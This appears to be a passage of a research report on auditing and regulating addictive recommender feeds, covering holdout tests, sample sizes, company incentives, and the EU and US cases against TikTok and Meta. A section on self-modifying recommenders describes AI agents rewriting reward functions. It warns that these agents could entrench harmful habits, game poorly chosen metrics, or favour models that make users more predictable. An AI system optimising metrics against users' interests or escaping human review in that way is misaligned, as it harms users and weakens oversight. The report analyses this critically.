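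The old version also needs maintenance. If engineers stop retraining the control group's models, its feed will grow stale, and almost any new version will look good by comparison. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect the systems behind both groups, as well as who is in each group.

### Holdouts, artificial accounts and donated data

Three instruments can supply the evidence, and they suit different questions.

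| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout experiment | Small effects on people's use and, with surveys, on regret and sleep | Time moved to other apps | The platform, ideally with an outside auditor |
| Sock-puppet audit | Large differences in what the feed recommends | Any effect on people | Researchers, regulators or the platform |
| Donated user data | What real people saw and did, including before the study | Causes, unless donors are randomly assigned; people who don't donate | Researchers with willing volunteers |

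A holdout experiment keeps a random group of users on a different version of the app for a long time. Moehring and colleagues recommend running it for at least 12 months, choosing a new group each year, and checking after one, six and twelve months how many people still use the app daily. Meta and Twitter have both run holdouts for years, withholding advertisements from some Meta users and personalised feeds from some Twitter users.

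The annual holdout in *Better Feeds* freezes nearly the whole product for the control group, so it measures the combined effect of a year's changes. This is useful for publicly checking whether a platform is getting better or worse for its users, but it can't show which change was responsible. In a test of a single remedy, the control group should receive every update except that remedy.

Sock-puppet audits give researchers exact control over what an account does, but their findings can go out of date quickly. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits after more than three years, which took them about nine person-months. The earlier audits had found that following accounts influenced the feed most, but the repeat found that watching videos did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also become less alike,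 with their average similarity, measured by hashtags, falling from 35 percent to 10 percent. An auditor needs such pairs in the baseline, because without them ordinary variation can look like the effect of a remedy.

The choice of metric also affected the results when Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries. A strict measure of shared hashtags showed almost no similarity between the feeds, while a lenient one showed around 65 percent. TikTok banned 20 of the accounts during or after the study. When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing, so the recommender may never have received them. Auditors should check their own accounts' data in the same way before concluding that a button has no effect.

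Artificial accounts can also test how a platform treats minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one minor and one adult of the same gender, location and interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The minors' accounts received few formal advertisements, and those showed no sign of targeting. Other commercial videos, such as influencers' promotions, closely matched the minors' interests. The same design could test whether TikTok's late-night recommendations to a 15-year-old's account differ from those to an adult's, but it could not measure whether 15-year-olds find it harder to stop watching.

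Donated data record the habits of real people. The Washington Post collected the histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos, to measure how hard each topic is to remove from a feed. For each video, its journalists counted how many of the previous 50 and next 50 videos were on the same topic, then compared the change after watched videos with the change after skipped ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reports that undoing the effect of one full view took 1.3 skips for cats or politics, and 2.2 for mental health.

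TikTok said the method was incomplete and did not reflect how its system works. A more specific reason for caution is that people choose when to watch and when to skip. Someone who watches a video about anxiety to the end may also search for the subject that evening, and the extra videos would then be partly a response to the search. The finding is good evidence that mental health videos persist in people's feeds, but weaker evidence that TikTok's ranking treats them differently from other videos.

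Volunteers are also unrepresentative of users in general. Of the 1,590 TikTok users in the addiction survey, 430 signed up to donate data, 187 returned to do so, and 107 had usable histories. Following the same donors before and after a remedy would reduce some of these problems, especially if researchers randomly chose who received it.

### How many people or accounts a test needs

A standard approximation gives the number of people required in each group:

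n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another, and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size at the 5 percent significance level. (The exact figure is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.)

Suppose a company wants to detect a one-minute fall in nightly use, and the standard deviation is 60 minutes. It needs 16 × 60², or 57,600, people per group. Detecting a half-minute fall would take four times as many. Detecting a 1.5-minute fall, like the one Kentucky says TikTok found, would take 25,600 per group.

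Adjusting for each person's use before the test can reduce these numbers, because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between heavy and light users. If use before the test has a correlation of 0.8 with use during it, the adjustment removes 64 percent of the variance. The company would then need about 20,700 people per group instead of 57,600.

Outside auditors work with far smaller samples than platforms do. With 20 artificial accounts per group, and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in the share of harmful content, an audit can reliably detect only changes of about 13 points or more. If a remedy halved harmful content from 20 percent of the feed to 10 percent, the audit would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the improvement. The table applies the formula to several tests. The figure for donated data uses a standard deviation of 45 minutes,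 derived from the results of Yang and colleagues.

| Test | Size of each group | Standard deviation | Smallest change it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, all users | 57,600 | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| Same holdout, heaviest 1% | 576 | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Same holdout, heaviest 0.1% | 58 | 60 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 107 data donors in two groups | 53 or 54 | 45 minutes | 25 minutes |
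| Sock-puppet audit | 20 | 15 points | 13 points |

A holdout large enough to detect a change in the average user can therefore be much too small to detect one in the people most at risk. A representative holdout would need 5.76 million people in each group to detect a one-minute change among the heaviest 1 percent of users. Moehring and colleagues recommend recruiting extra people from the heaviest 1 or 0.1 percent, and from other groups at particular risk, such as minors.

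### What a 68-account audit found about rabbit holes

People often say that TikTok leads users down rabbit holes, meaning that it responds to a passing interest with increasingly extreme or harmful videos. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, March 2026) tested part of this claim using 68 artificial accounts based in the United States. The audit covered climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

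For each of the four disputed topics, the researchers set up accounts on both sides. They gave every account an interest by having it search for the topic and watch 25 matching videos. The accounts then scrolled through the main feed for up to an hour a day, usually for 15 days. A language model classified each video. If the video matched the account's topic and side, the account watched it to the end, liked it and saved it. Most accounts did the same for cooking videos and skipped everything else within two seconds.

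Of these accounts, 32 began with an interest in both cooking and a disputed topic. Their feeds soon consisted largely of cooking, even after the researchers had them watch another 25 videos on the disputed topic. Another 32 began with only the disputed topic, eight accounts for each, and here the topics diverged:

| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days, all eight accounts | What happened to the feed |
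|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two vaccine videos each in 15 days. This doesn't fit well with the idea that TikTok pulls anyone who shows an interest in misinformation further into it. The political feeds don't fit it well either. They were full of politics almost from the start and stayed that way. Accounts that began on one side mostly received videos from that side, with no steady movement towards either side.

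The last four accounts watched political videos from both sides equally over nine days in January 2026. Their feeds leaned heavily towards videos opposing Donald Trump and the right, and the lean grew slightly. Earlier audits had found a tilt to the right around the 2024 election. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that events at the time may explain their result. They report a p-value of about 2 in 10²², which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A test on four accounts could produce a value that small only by counting many observations from each account, and those observations are not independent. The contrast between 6 climate videos and 5,117 political ones is much more convincing, since no plausible variation among eight accounts would produce it.

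The accounts liked and saved every cooking video they came across, so the recommender's pull towards cooking followed an interest they kept showing. Someone who believes the earth is flat but hates cooking might get a very different feed. The researchers doubt that cooking's popularity fully explains the pull, because vaccines and US politics have similarly popular hashtags but had very different results. TikTok may be holding back topics prone to misinformation, though the audit could not test this directly.

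A claim about rabbit holes therefore has to specify a topic, a period and a pattern of behaviour. TikTok could pass a test on vaccines and fail one on mental health, a topic that this audit did not cover and that was unusually persistent in the Washington Post's data. The accounts' interests were also fixed in advance, so the audit could detect changes in the feed but not whether weeks of watching would have changed a viewer's interests.

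### How a test can mislead

The most common danger is testing for too short a time, since a feed needs time to settle after a change. In the invented feed, each round of retraining leaves 60 percent of the remaining distance to the resting point, so it takes six rounds to bring that distance below 5 percent of where it started. With a stronger feedback loop, in which each round leaves 90 percent, it takes 29. Real effects can also outlast their cause. Luo and colleagues still found more late-night use eight weeks after the sleep-reminder campaign had ended. Stopping early can also hide a benefit, because a change that people come to appreciate may at first reduce their daily minutes, and a company that looks only at the first month may abandon it.

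Average use can improve while a minority gets worse. If a remedy cuts nightly use by five minutes for 95 people in every 100 but keeps the other five on the app for an extra hour, average use falls by 1.75 minutes and the remedy looks like a modest success. Separate results for heavy users would help to reveal this, provided that analysts identify those users from the baseline. If they pick whoever used the app most during the test, the remedy will have affected who is in the group, and the comparison will no longer be between similar people.

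Users can also shift their time to another app, as some reported doing in Kalra's experiment in India. If someone spends 60 fewer minutes a night on TikTok but 45 more on YouTube, their total time on the two apps falls by only 15 minutes, though TikTok's logs show a drop of 60. TikTok can't measure the YouTube increase from its own data, so it would have to ask a sample of people in both groups to share their phones' screen-time records.

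The hardest problem to notice is a company training its recommender on the same measure it uses to judge the result. If the objective penalises viewing between 1 and 5 a.m., the system can score better by keeping people watching longer between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., and they may lose just as much sleep. A survey question has the same weakness once the recommender ranks videos by predicted answers to it, because the system may find videos that people rate well immediately but regret watching the next morning. The company should therefore keep at least one measure out of both training and launch decisions. An outside survey of regret would work, and an auditor can run one without data from the company. If the company later starts optimising for those answers, the auditor will need a different question.

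## Whether companies and their automated systems correct themselves

A company could run all of these tests, learn that its feed keeps people up later than they want, and leave the feed unchanged because it makes money. Optimists would call this a business mistake, because people who feel worse off for using an app eventually delete it, and the company then loses the advertising revenue. If they are right, a company that looks far enough ahead will remove its algorithm's harmful habits without being told to.

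The question is more pressing now that some companies let AI agents redesign their recommenders, because the agents pursue whatever target the company sets.

### When restraint pays

Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model the optimistic view mathematically in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*. Each item an app shows earns some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, and the items that earn the most may satisfy users the least. More satisfied users are more likely to use the app again in the next period. Once someone has stepped away, their chance of using it is lower by a fixed fraction called friction. If friction is 0, people come back as readily as if they had never left, and if it is 1, they never return.

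In one of the paper's examples, moderately satisfied users have a 60 percent chance of continuing each period, and enthusiasts have a 99 percent chance. Revenue loses a tenth of its value for each period the company waits for it. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for these users, assuming that every visit earns 1.

| Friction | Value of a moderately satisfied user | Value of an enthusiast | Gain from creating an enthusiast |
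|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 9.17 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.07 | 9.84 | 4.77 |
| 0 | 6.40 | 9.91 | 3.51 |

If the company can turn a moderately satisfied user into an enthusiast by showing less lucrative items for a while, at a total cost of 4, doing so is worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the last. This restraint is most profitable when users who leave never return. Calvano and colleagues prove that higher friction can therefore leave users more satisfied, even though the company earns less.

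Friction also depends on the app's design and its rivals. Push notifications reduce friction because they let an app prompt people to return. An app faces more friction when its rival is more addictive, because people who move to the rival tend to stay there. The less addictive app then has more reason to please its users, and the more addictive one presumably has less.

A company might even gain from telling people to stop. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, adapt the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Viewing uses up a person's interest, much as foxes use up rabbits, and if the interest runs out, the viewing collapses too. A break gives interest time to recover. If the app answers a share p of visits with a suggestion to take a break, the long-run number of visits is

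λ = K/(1 − p) × (1 − r/(1 − p))

K is larger if interest recovers quickly. The ratio r is how fast the habit of visiting fades divided by how strongly recommendations reinforce it, so a low r means the feed strongly draws people back. Visits are highest at p = 1 − 2r if r is below one half, and at p = 0 otherwise. The table uses K = 100.

| r | Best share of visits to answer with a break | Visits: no breaks → best breaks | Items watched: no breaks → best breaks |
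|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 80 → 125 | 80 → 50 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75 → 100 | 75 → 50 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60 → 62.5 | 60 → 50 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 |

A company that cared only about visits would suggest the most breaks to the people most strongly drawn to its feed, and none to those weakly drawn to it. Someone concerned about compulsive use would want something close to this. But the formula counts visits that end in a suggested break, so a person with an r of 0.25 opens the app a third more often and watches a third less. In this model, a company that earns money from advertisements between videos would do best by never suggesting a break.

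Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on 1,000 simulated users based on real film ratings, and it raised long-term engagement by 5.98 percent. A simple rule that suggested a break once use passed a threshold raised it by 5.74 percent with the best threshold, but a slightly lower threshold reduced engagement. The researchers designed the simulated users to lose interest through overuse, and real viewers of short videos may not behave this way.

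### What the longest experiments found

The best-known example of profitable restraint is a Facebook experiment, lasting more than a year, in which the company sent some people only the notifications it considered relevant. Their time on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A typical test would have ended during the initial fall, and Facebook would have judged the change a failure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment in a summary of what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about long-term effects.

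*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues, describes two similar cases. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the controls on clickbait and on pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

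These results show that a company's long-term interest sometimes favours restraint. But they concern things that irritate people, such as pointless alerts and misleading headlines, and so give them an obvious reason to leave. None comes from a test of a feed that people enjoy and can't stop watching. Facebook's experiment also succeeded by the company's standards because people ended up spending more time on the app, which is good for them only if they wanted to.

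It is also unclear how often companies benefit from restraint. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that the effects of a product change rarely reverse over time. Netflix looked at 200 tests and found that in 95 percent of them it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. If overuse regularly drove people away, such reversals should be common, because changes that increase use would look good at first and bad later.

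However, few tests last long enough to detect this, since most in the industry run for two weeks or less. The experts said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds at a steadily slowing rate, only a little over a quarter of it is present after two weeks. Even a two-month test like Netflix's would have been too short to detect what Facebook found after two years. The experts also named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions to their rule, and a harmful habit of selection may well belong in that category.

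### Why overuse may cost a company little

In Calvano and colleagues' model, a company pleases its users because dissatisfied users are less likely to return. Compulsive users may return anyway. If a moderately satisfied user and an enthusiastic one both had a 99 percent chance of returning, the company would gain nothing by making the first user more satisfied. The company may therefore have the least reason to make corrections for the people who most need them.

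The evidence for this is indirect. In the survey of TikTok users described earlier, those most likely to be addicted came back about twice as often as those least likely to be, but the result does not show that they would never quit.

Reducing unwanted use could also be expensive for a company. Allcott and colleagues attributed 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. Suppose a company's revenue is proportional to viewing time, and removing the unwanted part cuts everyone's use by 31 percent. To break even, the company would need users to stay for 1.45 times as many months. If 5 percent of users quit each month, the average stay would have to rise from 20 months to 29. That might be achievable for an app that is losing users quickly because they feel they waste time on it, but it is much less likely for one that hardly anyone leaves.

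Meta (2022) described sending fewer notifications to very active Instagram users, who its models predicted would see more content without prompting. Fewer interruptions were probably welcome, but Meta gave up little, because these people were coming back anyway. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) adds that repetitive notifications feel like spam and lead people to switch them off, which gives the company another reason to limit them. Users can switch off notifications in a few seconds, but they have no equally easy remedy for compulsive scrolling, so Meta is under less pressure to reduce it.

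Companies also struggle to measure the harm. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, changes to ranking typically alter broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate a new ranking meant to favour "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in well-being between people who had the new ranking and people who had gone without it for six months.

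By the formula in the section on testing, this survey could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.018 standard deviations if the two groups were the same size. A fall of 0.3 among the worst-affected 5 percent of users would have lowered the average by only 0.015, so Facebook would probably have missed it. An internal document described measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Retention is much easier to measure, so the company tends to use it to decide what to launch.

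Even a mistake that costs the company money can persist, because a feed collects little data on videos it rarely shows. Luo and colleagues call this trap an "inaction zone". Without an intervention like the sleep-reminder campaign, a feed might never collect evidence that someone who watches thrillers at midnight would be happier with something calmer.

### What internal documents add

Documents disclosed in American lawsuits suggest that companies knew their tools for users had little effect. In its case against Meta, Massachusetts quoted a 2021 document about an option to hide like counts on posts. When people had to turn the option on themselves, 0.72 percent did, compared with 35 percent who left it on when it was the default. According to documents from 2022, young users rarely change their settings, and some found it "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings".

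An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general well-being. Hiding likes also does not limit use. The documents matter mainly because they imply that most users will not use other tools, such as time limits, if they have to find them and switch them on themselves.

The other prominent example is TikTok's time-limit prompts for teenagers, which cut average use by a minute and a half a day, according to Kentucky's complaint. That fall of 1.4 percent would mean little to a parent, but it is much larger than the 0.01 percent rise in engagement that TikTok's engineers counted as a gain. By that standard, a tool as effective as the one Allcott and colleagues offered, which cut use by 16 percent, would count as a huge loss.

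The companies point to the tools they have built. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021), a response to press coverage of leaked research, Meta argued that nobody had found a causal link between social media and addiction and that the average effect on well-being was not seriously harmful. It said it had nonetheless introduced nearly ten tools since 2018. One of them, Quiet Mode, mutes most push notifications and reminds people who open Facebook that they had meant to stay away. TikTok likewise pointed to its screen-time controls when the European Commission criticised its design.

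Meta's point about averages is consistent with the study of Manchester pupils, but an average can hide serious losses of time among a minority. The number of tools is also a weak defence if, as Meta's documents indicate, hardly anyone changes the settings. However, the states chose which documents to quote, and the rest of the record may be more favourable to the companies.

### Recommenders that rewrite their own code

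AI agents now do much of the work of improving YouTube's recommender. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model.

The first agent wakes every five minutes during its daily run to propose changes to the code of a ranking model and test them on past data. It works in three roles:

- As an optimiser specialist, it changes the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training.
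- As an architecture specialist, it changes the structure of the neural network.
- As a reward specialist, it changes what the model learns to pursue.

In the first two roles, the agent compares candidates by how accurately they predict past behaviour. This doesn't work for rewards, because a model with an easier goal makes smaller errors without being any more useful. The reward specialist searches users' logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then checks whether a model trained on the new reward gives high scores to videos that people later watched for a long time, or does well on a similar substitute measure.

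The second agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains the most promising, tests them on live users and stops the tests that are going badly. Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

The table shows the two reward changes that YouTube launched.

| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for the part of YouTube concerned |
|---|---|---|
| New reward, with a signal for whether the person is actively engaging with content | +0.05% | +0.17% |
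| Adjustment of four numbers in the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

The gains are small but statistically significant. On the second task, the agent took two weeks to find settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with about ten at most for people. On average, the agents' improvements on the YouTube-wide metric were larger than those from 64 percent of the team's ordinary launches.

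The metrics that improved are not public. The paper reproduces the agents' instructions but replaces the targets with "Metric#1" and "Metric#2". The engineers describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction and mention survey responses, watch time and retention among roughly a hundred available signals. A rise of 0.05 percent might mean people were slightly more satisfied or watched slightly more.

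Unlike ordinary retraining, this system can rewrite the reward itself. If a harmful habit lowered the target metrics, the agents could discover this and remove the habit, perhaps before any engineer noticed it. But the same process would strengthen a habit that raised those metrics, running a hundred experiments a week. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined reward can improve a model's score on past data while making users less satisfied. Live tests should catch some of these errors, but if the live metrics are also badly chosen, only the people reviewing the results can catch the problem.

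The arrangement also resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which could favour programs that made their users easier to predict. There is no evidence that YouTube's agents have selected such a model, but nothing in the published description rules it out.

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system meant to run without people. One agent reads new research and proposes an idea, another writes the code, a third turns past successes and failures into written advice, and a fourth coordinates them. In a seven-day test on a shopping platform in Southeast Asia, the resulting model raised advertising revenue by 1.85 percent and the click rate by 1.02 percent. The engineers do not report whether shoppers were happy with what they clicked or bought, and a week is too short to learn whether any of them later stopped using the platform.

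### How inventive the agents are

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) gives some reason to doubt that automated systems are likely to find better goals for a feed by themselves. The researchers gave agents based on three language models twelve hours to improve each of six recommenders. The agents improved on the originals in 35 of 42 combinations of agent and task, and the average improvement across all 42 was 16.1 percent.

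Most of the 4,425 experiments were routine engineering. Fifty-nine percent combined the predictions of several models, 26.2 percent adjusted existing settings, and 6.6 percent changed the training procedure. Only 1 percent, or about 44 experiments, changed the objective function, which defines what the model is trained to achieve.

This doesn't prove that the agents can't question a goal. Tian and colleagues scored every attempt by how accurately it predicted people's recorded choices, so an agent that trained its model to reduce regret would have scored worse. YouTube's reward specialist was instructed to look for new rewards and found one. Language models have also improved since both studies.

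When the researchers gave one of the agents a library of ideas from published papers and competition winners, it scored 13.35 percent higher than when it brainstormed its own. The agent could implement good ideas but rarely thought of them. Engineers who want a feed that people regret less should therefore probably ask the agent for one explicitly and provide a way to measure regret.

### What the target would have to include

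The target would need a measure of unwanted minutes, with a separate result for the people who lose the most time. YouTube has done something similar with content. Its engineers described a change in 2021 designed to reduce the "unhealthy" videos seen by the 5 percent of users most exposed to them.

Such a measure would work better as a limit than as a term added to engagement, which would let agents offset a rise in unwanted minutes with a larger rise in viewing. YouTube's agents can already follow limits, as their instructions include a rule that a third unnamed metric must not rise by more than 1 percent. If that metric were unwanted minutes and the rule applied to each launch separately, 50 launches a year could still raise it by 64 percent. To prevent this, the company would have to compare each new version with a fixed baseline, such as the year-long holdout groups that Moehring and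 colleagues recommend.

Speed is a harder problem, because by the earlier calculation, detecting a one-minute change among the heaviest 1 percent of users takes 5.76 million people in each group. No platform could run a hundred such tests a week, so the agents would need quicker signals that predict later regret. Looking for those signals in ordinary logs is risky, because people who use an app heavily differ in many ways from those who don't. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which standard methods for estimating long-term effects from such data sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

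Sigerson and colleagues report that signals learned from experiments are more trustworthy, but that finding good ones usually takes a large collection of long experiments, which few platforms have. For compulsive use, those experiments would also need to include surveys about regret. A company would have to run the experiments and work out which early signals predicted the survey answers before giving those signals to its agents. Neither YouTube nor Alibaba reports having done this. The people who review the agents' results would also have to reject launches that raised revenue but broke the limit, and by the break-even calculation above, following that rule could be expensive.

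## What regulators and courts can order

A company may lose revenue by reducing unwanted use, but a regulator or court can order it to do so anyway. An order's effect depends on which part of the system it covers, and most existing measures leave in place something that can bring the habit back.

| What the measure reaches | Example | What can keep the habit going |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | American orders to delete unlawfully collected data | New data showing the same behaviour |
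| Model | American orders to delete models trained on such data | A new model with the old objective |
| Objective | The European Commission's November 2026 case against TikTok | People's own routines and the accounts they follow |
| User controls | A non-personalised feed that American teenagers can choose | Users who never change their settings |
| Interface | The Commission's February 2026 case over endless scrolling and autoplay | The ranking |
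| Access by age | Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s | The feed, which stays the same for everyone else |

Age limits are the bluntest of these measures. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that most EU governments now favour bans for teenagers, which she considers a quick fix. A ban may spare a 14-year-old many wasted hours, but they will get the same feed at 16. Adults lose time too, and Allcott and colleagues' estimate of 48 unwanted minutes a day was based entirely on adults.

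### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has made several companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures, after alleging that the company had misled users about the technology. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

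This is a strong remedy for misuse of data, because the company loses what it gained and nobody has to verify that an unlearning algorithm worked. But both cases concerned how the company had obtained or used the data, and a feed can learn a harmful habit from lawfully collected data. The company could also train a replacement on next month's logs, and the habit would probably return, as it did in the invented feed that engineers reset to zero.

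The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is a better precedent. Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, so the complaint concerned what the system did. The FTC required the company to delete the images and the models built from them. It also barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, which stopped the company from building the same system again. For a feed, the equivalent would be a lasting restriction on the objective its algorithm optimizes.

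### The case against TikTok's addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission challenge a recommender's design directly. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and published two sets of preliminary findings about the feed in 2026. Neither is a final decision that TikTok broke the law.

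The February findings concern endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm its users. PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that investigators were concerned about minors' use at night and about how often people reopen the app. Looking at how often people reopen the app is sensible, because the likely addicts in Yang and colleagues' survey differed from other users much more in how often they came back than in how long they stayed.

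The Commission judged TikTok's existing screen-time tools ineffective because people can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Commission makes preliminary finding*, lists the changes the Commission has in mind: limiting or disabling addictive features over time, enforcing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. The Commission said little about how TikTok should adapt the recommender until November.

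### The rabbit-hole case

On 6 November the European Commission published its preliminary findings on what it calls the rabbit-hole effect of TikTok's "For You" feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it argues that the feed recommends more of a type of content the more someone interacts with it, and that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

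*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as diaries of what someone eats in a day. They argue that each video may be harmless on its own but hundreds in a row are harmful, so stricter moderation would not solve the problem.

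The Commission also concluded that TikTok's remedies fail. TikTok uses "dispersion" to avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row, but the Commission considers this ineffective. It says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues judged the button less harshly in their audit. The Commission may have tested it for longer, or on topics that are harder to remove. Outsiders can't tell, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

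The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. It also wants usable controls and regular testing. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no similar enforcement elsewhere.

How much this would change depends on what it means to stop relying on viewing time. It could mean giving predicted viewing time a weight of zero in the formula from the first section, so that the ranking no longer rewards it, which is feasible. It could also mean that TikTok stops using past viewing as evidence of any kind, including evidence about how someone would answer a survey. That would be much harder, because TikTok has so few survey answers that it has to predict the rest from behaviour.

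Basing recommendations on users' explicit preferences would not fully protect them. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more diet videos, and a feed that supplied them would still be harmful. The change would do more for people who watch such videos without wanting them.

Dittmer reports that TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, but *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that the company hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about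 $11 billion.

That is the maximum, and the decision could be a long way off. Cecilia Isola, a researcher at the Italian foundation SERICS, told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more after the preliminary findings. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against TikTok, with no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The Act allows interim measures in urgent cases.

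### Two proposed European laws

The Commission has meanwhile proposed two laws that would set more specific rules. Neither is in force.

The first, the KIDS Act, dates from September 2026. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make it very weak. In the earlier example of two clips, the more compelling clip still ranked first when the survey forecast had half the weight of the viewing forecast. A platform using those weights would not be relying solely on engagement, but it would still rank the clips in the same order. To change the ranking, the law would need to limit the weight on engagement or require tests of the result.

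The second, the Digital Fairness Act, followed on 11 November. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would replace an existing consumer-protection directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty obligations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The act's main proposal for feeds is an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

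The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate covers much more than feeds, including subscriptions and influencer marketing.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. Hardly anyone on Instagram turned on the option to hide like counts, which supports her argument. A law that made "off" the default would reach far more people than an off switch, though the switch might help many of those who would use it.

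### American verdicts and settlements

American cases have produced larger payments than European ones and several detailed lists of changes to the apps. Jury verdicts alone do little to change a feed. The jury in KGM's case could order Google and Meta to compensate her, but not to change how they rank videos.

States can ask a judge to order changes to a platform. New Mexico won a trial against Meta in 2026, in a case centred on protecting children from predators. techyes' *Meta new mexico jury verdict* quotes the state saying it will seek court-ordered changes to Meta's platforms, and Meta saying it will appeal.

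The largest settlement came on 26 August, eight days into another trial. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. It admitted no wrongdoing. A month later TikTok settled a similar case with Alabama. The table takes the terms for teenagers from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Huamani's *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026), and the payments from Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026).

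| Term | Meta | TikTok, in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
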